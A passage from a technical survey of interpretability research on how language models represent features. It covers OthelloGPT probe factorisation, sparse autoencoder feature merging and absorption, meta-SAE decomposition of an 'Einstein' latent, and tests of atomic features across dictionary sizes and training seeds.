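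Edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The experiment confirms that the network uses the information along these directions, but it can't show whether the network treats those directions as products. Lee and colleagues also tried a range of edit strengths on each test position, which probably makes both methods look more effective than they are.

Cao and colleagues show that the probe directions can be factored, but they do not claim that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours. The factors aren't unique, because a change to the map $M$ can cancel out a change to the colour embeddings. Training the probe from different seeds moved the angle between colour embeddings from 131 to 105 degrees, while accuracy stayed the same. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one of these embeddings as a vector that the network stores.

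A stronger test would check whether the factors can predict cases left out of the fit. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products to the activations of several networks, including language models that had read simple sentences. For those sentences, the roles were subject, verb and object, and the fillers were words. In one exploratory experiment, they left some word-role pairings out of the training data, and the fitted model still approximated the activations for those pairings. In Othello, one could leave out every board on which b2 is mine, learn b2's embedding from boards where it is yours or empty, and then predict the direction for "b2 is mine". This prediction should fail if the 192 directions are unrelated.

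### Why a search for sums misses the products

Suppose that the direction for each square state were a sum of a square vector and a colour vector, $w_{s,c} = u_s + v_c$. The score would then be

$$\ell_{s,c} = u_s \cdot h + v_c \cdot h$$

A search for a general "b1" direction and a general "mine" direction that add up to "b1 is mine" is bound to fail. If directions were sums of this kind, the probe's score for each colour on a square would be a square term plus a colour term. The square term is the same for all three colours, so only the colour term affects which colour scores highest. The colour term doesn't depend on the square, so the probe would have to give all 64 squares the same colour. "b1 is mine" may still be built from a square and a colour in some other way.

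Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the same difficulty with a duck sitting on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same total whichever animal is on top. An outer product of the two vectors preserves their order, but it turns $m$ features into as many as $m^2$ vectors, one for each pair. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations by adding directions, so at best it will learn a separate direction for each pair, and it may never find the rare pairs.

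There are only 192 square states, so a dictionary for OthelloGPT has plenty of room to list them all, but the list would not show that "b1 is mine" and "c1 is mine" share a colour. Zhang and McCoy demonstrate this problem with words and roles. They calculated an autoencoder from their fitted tensor products, with one latent for each word-role pair, and it explained 96% of the variance in the activations on average. An autoencoder whose latents all look atomic can therefore follow exactly from a representation built from products, and inspecting the latents one at a time would not reveal that structure.

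One proposed remedy is to put multiplication into the autoencoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder, so that a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent can jointly produce a direction for Starbucks that neither produces alone. Leaving out the triples, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

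where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $a_i$ is its usual decoder direction, and $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction for the pair. Across four language models, this raised the F1 scores of probes trained on the latents by about 8% on average, with a similar reconstruction error.

A decoder that multiplies latents together would not be enough for Othello. Suppose an autoencoder had separate latents for a1, b1, "mine" and "yours". On a board where a1 is mine and b1 is yours, all four are active, and so are all four products of a square and a colour. The same latents and products are active if the discs swap colours, so which ones are active does not show which colour is on which square. The binding matrix avoids this problem because it multiplies each square by its own colour before adding the results, whereas the decoder multiplies totals for the whole board.

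Networks can sometimes store factors separately instead of storing their combinations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines a network whose training data depended on five independent factors, and calculates that storing them jointly, as a tensor product, would need 242 dimensions. Storing them separately would need about 10, and 11 were enough to explain 95% of the variance in the network's activations. The network could store each factor on its own because the factors were independent. OthelloGPT cannot store a list of squares apart from a list of colours, because the legal moves depend on which colour is on which square.

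The products in the binding matrix combine a square's fixed vector with a colour's fixed vector, and the result is still a linear measurement of the activations. Stability requires a product of two facts that change from board to board. Even if the network does build its board from squares and colours, it would still need a non-linear step, such as the neuron $\text{ReLU}(c + e - 1)$, to compute stability.

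## An "Einstein" latent that decomposes into scientist, Germany and fame

One latent in a sparse autoencoder for the 2019 language model GPT-2 small is active on references to Albert Einstein. Its decoder direction is roughly a weighted sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German names and a few other things, although the latent looks like a single concept. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) reported this decomposition in *Showing SAE latents are not atomic using meta-SAEs* and took it as evidence that latents are not atomic.

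This is vector composition in the autoencoder's dictionary. The network itself might still have a single Einstein feature, or it might have several that the autoencoder merged.

### Why an autoencoder merges colours and shapes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the merging with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Suppose each of the six has its own direction of length one, all six directions are perpendicular to one another, and every input has one colour and one shape. The activation vector for a blue square is then $c + s$, where $c$ is the direction for "blue" and $s$ is the direction for "square".

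A dictionary with six latents rebuilds this vector from two of them, each with an activation of 1. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one latent, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, as in the earlier example of merging.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
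| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The two features in that example always appear together, but the merged latents still have the lower penalty here, where only a third of blue things are square. The saving grows with the number of properties. If each input also had one of three sizes, merging would reduce the sum from 3 to 1.73, but the dictionary would need 27 latents instead of nine. A larger dictionary therefore has room for more merged latents.

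A "blue square" latent must stay off for blue circles and red squares, and the autoencoder's encoder can arrange this:

$$z = \sqrt{2}\;\text{ReLU}\big(x\cdot(c+s) - 1\big)$$

The product $x\cdot(c+s)$ is 2 for a blue square, 1 for an input with only one of the two properties, and 0 for an input with neither. The hypothetical stability neuron, $\text{ReLU}(c+e-1)$, does the same calculation, but here the autoencoder does it, so the latent would get an AUROC of 1 for "blue square" even if the network never combined the two properties.

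Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made an early version of this argument and added that some rare features might not appear in the dictionary, even as part of a combination.

The same arithmetic applies when one feature implies another. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small network trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including names such as "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent was active instead. This is called *feature absorption*. The new latent covers both "female" and "Lily", so the general latent can stay off, which lowers the penalty but means that the general latent misses some female words.

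### Toy models with known parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have tested autoencoders on small artificial networks whose features they chose themselves. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input had one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions and learned to recover them. It stored the two features in each set at opposite ends of an axis, and the two axes were perpendicular.

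Anders and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations. When both features in an input had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders found even a single original direction. The others mostly learned pairs of features. When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly.

Readers of the post objected that this was not a failure. When the features have equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal between two of the original directions, so the pairs are a more natural description of the data. Anders accepted this criticism of the first dataset. Another reader pointed out that the autoencoder's training data contain no information about which axes the researchers had in mind. In this toy model, the original features are special only because the network's output layer has a separate unit for each, and the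 autoencoder is not trained on that layer.

In a further experiment, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, so the penalty should favour the original features. If the strengths $a$ and $b$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty for separate latents is $a+b$ on a pair, which averages 1, and it averages 0.5 on a single feature. With four latents along the diagonals, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger strength, which averages 0.94 on pairs and 0.71 on single features. Over all inputs, the average penalty is 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for diagonal ones.

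The autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably. Training seems to get stuck here, since the objective favors the right answer. In the comments, Till made a similar observation about the first experiment, where few of the autoencoders had come close to the solution with the lowest loss.

Anders and colleagues also tried penalising decoder directions for being similar to each other, but it made no difference. The penalty couldn't have favoured the original features in this toy model, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four original directions.

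Merging was much less of a problem in a toy model from *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026). Its main version had 50 dimensions and up to 100 known features, each present in 20% of inputs independently of the others. Bolik et al. took the latents active when two features appeared together and compared them with the latents active when either feature appeared alone. A latent for "blue square" would make these two sets differ, because it is active for the pair but not for blue or square alone. The overlap between the sets was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means they are identical. The features' independence probably explains much of the difference from the earlier toy model. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, each present in only 4% of inputs, and these autoencoders had at most 100 latents.

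Results from real language models were less tidy. Bolik and colleagues compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in a fixed sentence. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. If latents were simply a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep all the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

Merged latents could cause this, but the evidence for it is weak. The trend was similar in autoencoders designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers of one model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may have represented those properties before the layer the researchers examined.

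### Stitching latents from one dictionary into another

If larger dictionaries merge features, some of their latents should add nothing to what a smaller dictionary already contains. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call *stitching*, and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if an added latent supplies missing information, and rises if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

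Trying every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between decoder directions instead. They classed a latent as *novel* if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and as a *reconstruction latent* otherwise.

Small dictionaries leave out information that larger ones include. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding all the novel latents to the smallest dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. Differences between training runs cannot explain most of the novelty, because only about 6% of latents lacked a counterpart when two dictionaries of the same size were compared.

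Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" is to both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues took these as a sign of merging. They concluded that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce a complete list of atomic features, although other researchers argue that larger dictionaries do recover them.

The 0.7 threshold is poorly suited to finding merged latents, though. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.577 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three parts.

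The Einstein latent comes from the dictionary with 49,152 latents. Its closest match in the dictionary with 3,072 latents has a cosine similarity of only 0.39. It is therefore novel under the stitching rule, even though it is the standard example of a latent made of simpler parts.

### A dictionary for the dictionary

The decomposition of the Einstein latent comes from a *meta-SAE*, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. It treats each decoder direction $d_i$ as if it were an activation vector and rebuilds it from a few directions $u_k$ of its own, called *meta-latents*:

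$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k m_{ik}\, u_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, and most of the weights $m_{ik}$ are zero. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on all 49,152 decoder directions. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55.47% of the variance.

An earlier meta-SAE of the same size, which Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained on the same kind of dictionary, gave the following weights for Einstein:

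| Meta-latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomy and the cosmos | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The squares of the six meta-latents' weights add up to 0.37, so if the meta-latents are roughly perpendicular and the offset is small, they account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and that the remainder may represent something unique to him.

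Other latents also have recognisable parts. The parts of a latent for rugby include sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. In another experiment, a latent for "talk" in one dictionary corresponded to seven in a dictionary twice the size. All seven shared a meta-latent for talking and speaking, and most also had others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for the start of a sentence.

To check such interpretations on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a short description of each latent and meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents that make up one latent and asked which of five latent descriptions matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

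This test is easier than it sounds because the four wrong answers described randomly chosen latents, so recognising the general topic was often enough. Choosing between Einstein, Edison and Newton would have been harder. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description after seeing the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify.

An ordinary dictionary of about the same size contains directions similar to the meta-latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent with the most similar direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary are thus roughly sums of latents in a small one. This doesn't show that the small dictionary's latents are atomic, because they may also be mixtures.

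### What the sum leaves open

At least two kinds of network could produce the Einstein decomposition. One has separate features for science, Germany and fame, which the autoencoder merges because they are all active whenever a text mentions Einstein. The other has a single Einstein feature, stored close to the features for related concepts. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since Einstein always implies the other properties.

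Coloured shapes are an imperfect model for the Einstein latent. "Blue" and "square" together identify a blue square, but there are many famous German scientists, and a capital E narrows them down only a little. If the network distinguishes Einstein from all the others at this layer, it probably relies at least partly on what remains of the latent's direction after the decomposition.

Later parts of the network can also read that remainder. Call it $r$, and let $w$ be the weights of a later neuron. When the Einstein latent has an activation of 1, it contributes

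$$w\cdot d = \sum_k m_k\,(w\cdot u_k) + w\cdot r$$

to the neuron's input, leaving out the small offset. If the six meta-latents account for 37% of the squared length, $r$ has a length of about $\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$. A neuron with weights along $r$ would receive 79% of the strongest possible signal from Einstein and nothing from the six meta-latents. That neuron would read Einstein as one feature, even though much of the latent's direction is a sum of other concepts.

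The figure of 55.47% shows that the dictionary has structure. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and if the decoder directions and meta-latents were all random, the best four of 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5% of a typical direction.

However, a meta-SAE can also explain a lot of variance when a dictionary contains near-copies. Suppose seven latents for "talk" each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the others. A single meta-latent pointing along their average would explain 74% of the squared length of each. This would show that the seven latents are related, but not that any of them combines several concepts.

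A reader of the post made a similar objection, that even an ideal dictionary might allow a smaller, somewhat inaccurate meta-SAE if the meta-SAE could ignore rare properties. One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. That is a very strict standard. Storing Einstein near other scientists may be useful to a network, for example because one neuron can then respond to all of them, but the network could still use "Einstein" as a feature in its own right.

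Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also tested whether a latent's parts affect GPT-2's predictions separately. When they replaced the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris, GPT-2 gave higher probability to France, French, Europe and the euro than to the correct answers for Tokyo. They then removed three of Tokyo's four meta-latents and added one from Paris, for features of Romance languages. This changed the predicted language and currency, but the predicted country and continent were still Japan and Asia.

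The result is weak evidence that parts of a latent can have separate effects. The researchers searched every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they could not change every combination of attributes. Some of the successful edits are also hard to explain. In one edit, they removed three meta-latents, including one for references to Japan, yet the model still placed Tokyo in Japan. In another, adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France.

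### A control that involves the network

More analysis of the decoder directions cannot show whether the network has one Einstein feature or several smaller ones. If both kinds of network lead to the same dictionary, a meta-SAE will decompose the latent the same way in each. A useful control has to compare how the rest of the network responds to different ways of dividing the latent.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, developed such a comparison for whole latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and kept only a subset $S$ of their contributions:

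$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{i\in S} z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $h_0$ contains everything else in the activations and stays fixed. They measured the model's behaviour $g(S)$ for several hundred subsets, then tested how well a sum of separate effects, one for each latent, predicts it. Their measure is the share of variance that the best such sum $a$ leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\lVert g - a\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

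A low value means that removing one latent has nearly the same effect whichever of the others are present.

As a control, Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution into 16 new pieces by randomly rotating the original ones within the space they span. The latents left less variance unexplained than the rotated pieces in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variance was 2.2% for latents and 12.0% for rotated pieces. The autoencoder's particular division of the activations, as well as the subspace, therefore corresponds to something in how the network responds.

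The same control could test the parts of a single latent. One could divide the Einstein latent's contribution into its six meta-latents and the remainder, remove each of the 128 possible subsets, and measure predictions about physics, nationality and fame. If the meta-latents have more independent effects than random rotations of the same seven pieces, the network probably treats them as separate parts. If not, the decomposition may only describe the dictionary. The measured behaviours must respond non-linearly, because for a linear response every division of the latent gives a value of zero.

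A simpler comparison would replace the latent's contribution with the sum of its meta-latents, rescaled to the original length. If the model still completes sentences about Einstein correctly, but fails when given only the part of the latent that the meta-latents don't capture, then the meta-latents account for most of the latent's effect. The opposite result would favour a single feature.

### Training latents that resist decomposition

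Researchers have also tried to train autoencoders that don't merge features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must each larger group. In the example with colours and shapes, a first group of six latents is too small to give each of the nine combinations its own latent, which favours latents for individual colours and shapes. On artificial data with known general and specific features, an ordinary autoencoder's general latents switched off when a specific feature was present, while the nested version's stayed on. The nested version reconstructs language-model activations slightly less accurately.

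*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes decoder directions closer to perpendicular. This also favours the six latents, because "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, whereas "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an autoencoder and a meta-SAE together and penalises the autoencoder for each direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's version of the decoder direction $d_i$, the penalty for that latent is

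$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate that depends on $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a direction of length one, a squared error of 0.45 gives a penalty of 0.64. Training adds the average penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the autoencoder's usual loss. It alternates between ten steps for the autoencoder and five for the meta-SAE. The autoencoder's steps move its directions away from their current reconstructions, and the meta-SAE then learns to reconstruct the new directions.

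Levinson tested this on a layer of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The table compares the best setting with an ordinary autoencoder.

| Measure | Change with joint training |
|---|---|
| Average co-occurrence between latents | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score | 7.6% higher (0.230 to 0.248) |
| Squared reconstruction error | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the language model's loss when it uses the reconstruction | 3.1% instead of 2.5% |

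The co-occurrence measure is the average absolute correlation between whether one latent is on and whether another is. For the interpretability score, a language model reads a description of a latent and tries to tell real examples from altered ones, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. Joint training improved this score by a small but statistically clear amount, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher. Results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, also suggested better interpretability, but those autoencoders had not finished training.

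Lower co-occurrence does not always mean that latents are more atomic. In the example with colours and shapes, two different colours never appear together, and neither do two different shapes, so each of these pairs of latents has a correlation of −0.5. A colour and a shape have a correlation of 0. The average absolute correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.2. Every pair of the nine merged latents has a correlation of −0.125, so their average is 0.125 and the merged dictionary looks better by this measure. Levinson's penalty still discourages merging here, because a meta-SAE could easily rebuild the nine merged directions from six parts.

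The examples of successful separation also differ from Einstein because they involve alternative meanings of one word, whereas the Einstein latent combines properties that are all true of him at once. An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training produced a separate latent for each meaning. For "cookies", it separated the food from the files in a web browser. Separation did not always make a latent easier to describe. The original "too" latent had an interpretability score of 0.727, while the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

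Levinson notes that a separate latent for Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry. A stronger penalty did not help. At the highest weight Levinson tried, co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to an overly strong penalty forcing directions apart even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data, as it may well do for Einstein and other scientists.

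## Letter prefixes in embedding models, and features that recur across dictionaries

If autoencoders merge features because their dictionaries are too small or too sparse, a better dictionary might still find features that don't decompose any further. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such atomic features exist. Their clearest example is a latent for words that start with "a", which appears in a small dictionary, is missing from a medium-sized one and appears again in a large one.

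### Splitting and absorption

Researchers have known since 2023 that latents change with the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example of *feature splitting* from Bricken and colleagues, who found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text instead. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues studied a related problem, absorption, which kept the "female" latent from activating on "Lily".

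Both effects make the features appear to depend on the dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, and concluded that autoencoders don't find such a set. Anyone who believes in atomic features has to explain why dictionaries of different sizes contain different features.

### A postulate and a uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues start from a stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that a network's vector for any input $x$ is exactly

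$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions, no $z_i(x)$ is negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any one input. The total number of features, $M$, can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The directions must also be different enough that two different combinations of $K$ features never produce the same vector.

From this they proved that the decomposition is unique in the following sense. If another dictionary also reproduces every vector exactly, some input needs at least $K$ of its features to be active. If that dictionary has the same $M$ and $K$, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, some input needs at least $2K$ of them.

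The theorem depends on a *richness* condition. For every set of $K$ features, there must be inputs on which only those features are active, and their strengths must vary enough that the inputs don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For two features, the pairs of strengths can't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

The coloured shapes do not meet this condition. Every blue square has "blue" and "square" at strength 1, so all blue squares lie on a single line, and one "blue square" direction reproduces them perfectly. That is why nine merged latents could compete with six separate ones. If the two strengths varied freely, no single direction would be enough. The condition also requires every combination to occur, but nothing is both wholly blue and wholly red, and no word starts with both "ab" and "ap".

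So the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues point out that its conclusion is so strong that it could even count as evidence against the postulate. They therefore derived predictions that real dictionaries could contradict.

### What an undersized dictionary should contain

Nobody knows $M$, and any practical dictionary is probably too small. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ whenever

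$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder $T(m)$, so it should keep the common features that a small dictionary found and add rarer ones.

The proof assumes that, for any two features, each often appears without the other, that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that the researcher has allowed the right number of active latents. The guarantee is also weak, because if the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of $m$. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict what percentage of latents should match in practice, although simulated dictionaries recovered far more features than guaranteed.

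Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets. A large enough dictionary should also have latents for both a general feature and its special cases. This last prediction required a separate theorem because a special case never appears without the general feature.

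### Matches across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two *embedding models*, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts by comparing their vectors. The researchers trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. These autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations for each text instead of using a sparsity penalty, with $k$ rising from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the largest.

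They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a matching direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The last column of the table gives the share of latents that had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed.

| Latents in dictionary | Larger dictionaries compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Match in another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
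| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents persist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries replace everything with finer pieces. But 4,096 is the most favourable of the three sizes. In the dictionary with 32,768 latents, nearly half the directions don't recur even when only the seed changes.

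Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. In the larger dictionaries, frequency predicted persistence with an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.92. This difference could also arise without atomic features, because an autoencoder trains on fewer examples of a rare pattern and so learns its direction less reliably.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of data. One pair of mixtures had no datasets in common, and only one of the two included Wikipedia. Depending on the pair, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the median was 1% and never more than 15% matched.

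This comparison shows that the dictionaries have more in common than broad similarities in the data would produce, but not that the shared latents are atomic. Einstein appears alongside physics and Germany in almost any collection of texts, so a merged "Einstein" latent could recur across datasets too. At the 0.7 threshold, a merged latent can also match one of its parts.

### How "starts with a" disappears and returns

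Peng and colleagues tested whether dictionaries recover general and specific features together, using continents and countries, biological classifications, and the first letters of words. For the letters, they embedded 200,000 common English words one at a time. For each prefix of one or two letters, they chose the latent and threshold that best identified the words that began with it in one half of the list, then scored them on the other half. Average scores for both general and specific categories were highest in the two largest dictionaries.

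In the Gemini dictionaries, the score for "a" fell as the dictionaries got larger, then recovered. The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activate a latent. Directions are expressed in terms of the largest dictionary's latents, which Peng and colleagues use as stand-ins for the true atoms.

| Latents in dictionary | Direction of latent | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
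|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a" plus a little of each child | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0.873 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap" + 0.34 "a" | 0.003 | 0.887 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.749 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
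| 131,072 | "ap" | 0.003 | 0.798 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the middle dictionary, the latents for "ab" and "ap" contain some of the "a" direction, so the "a" latent is often off for words with those prefixes. The largest dictionary has separate latents for "a", "ab" and "ap", and a word that starts with "ab" usually activates both the "a" and "ab" latents, as "ap" words do with theirs.

Peng and colleagues call directions that combine several atoms *molecules*. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for a family of features such as pet, dog and cat, that latent's direction is "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If it has room for two, the latents are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither is active for all pets. If it has room for three, each feature can have its own latent.

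The table also shows a weakness in the persistence test. The middle dictionary's "a" latent has almost the same direction as the one in the largest dictionary, so it would count as a match, yet it misses most "ab" words. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the share of persistent latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fell from 72.6% to 59.7%.

The return of "a" isn't clearly an effect of dictionary size, because $k$ quadrupled over the same range. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries a $k$ of 128 too, the dip disappeared. They retrained the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, but not the one with 2,048 latents from the table. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. So a larger $k$ alone may be enough to bring back the parent feature, by letting it be active at the same time as its children.

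### When one feature implies another

Even with the right size and sparsity, a parent and child don't have unique directions. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the strengths of the parent and child, with directions $a_p$ and $a_c$. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

The first term on the right gains $\lambda z_c\,a_p$ and the second loses the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

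Suppose that the child is active only when the parent is, and that $\lambda$ is zero or more. The new parent strength is then zero when the parent is inactive, because both original strengths are zero, and above zero when the parent is active. The child's strength doesn't change. Both versions therefore have the same number of latents, active on exactly the same inputs, but the child's direction is different. If the original directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new child direction has a cosine similarity of −0.45 with the parent direction.

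The ambiguity exists only because the child feature implies the parent. If the child could occur alone, the new version would also switch on the parent latent for those inputs, and sparsity would favour $\lambda = 0$.

A negative $\lambda$ can produce absorption. With $\lambda = -1$, the parent's new strength is $z_p - z_c$ and the child's direction is $a_c + a_p$. If both features always have strength 1 when present, the parent latent is off whenever the child latent is on, so one fewer latent is active. If the child is stronger than the parent on some inputs, the parent latent would need a negative activation, which the autoencoder doesn't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that such inputs exist, and this assumption rules out absorption in their theorem. A small $k$ makes absorption easier, because a parent activation that has shrunk but is still positive can drop out of the $k$ largest.

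The same reasoning applies to corners and edges in Othello. Under Du and colleagues' labelling rule, "b1 is stable" implies "a corner on this edge is occupied", just as "starts with ab" implies "starts with a". The activations don't determine the angle between a stability direction and a corner direction, so the cosine similarity between the two latents, whether high or low, would be weak evidence for or against vector composition. Comparing the boards on which the latents are active is safer.

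Absorption is also a risk in Othello, since facts about the board are either true or false and the network may store them at nearly constant strengths. A corner latent could then switch off whenever a neighbouring disc is stable. Latent 917 in the Othello study mostly does not show this problem, since it is on for most boards where its corner is occupied.

Sparsity may matter even more here than for text. Late in a game, around 50 squares are occupied, so a dictionary with a separate latent for each disc needs about 50 active latents. An autoencoder that allows far fewer must combine several squares in one latent, even if the network represents each square separately.

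### What disagreement between seeds means

Du and colleagues suggested that their stability latents might be compositions because the results varied between two training runs. Those runs used two different networks, but later work shows that variation between runs doesn't imply composition even when the autoencoders are trained on a single network.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 autoencoders trained from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, the researchers measured how many of the other autoencoders' dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

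The latents that rarely recur across seeds still concentrate in a similar subspace in each dictionary, so the main directions of that subspace in one dictionary also describe the rarely recurring latents in another. Each autoencoder seems to learn different directions within roughly the same subspace.

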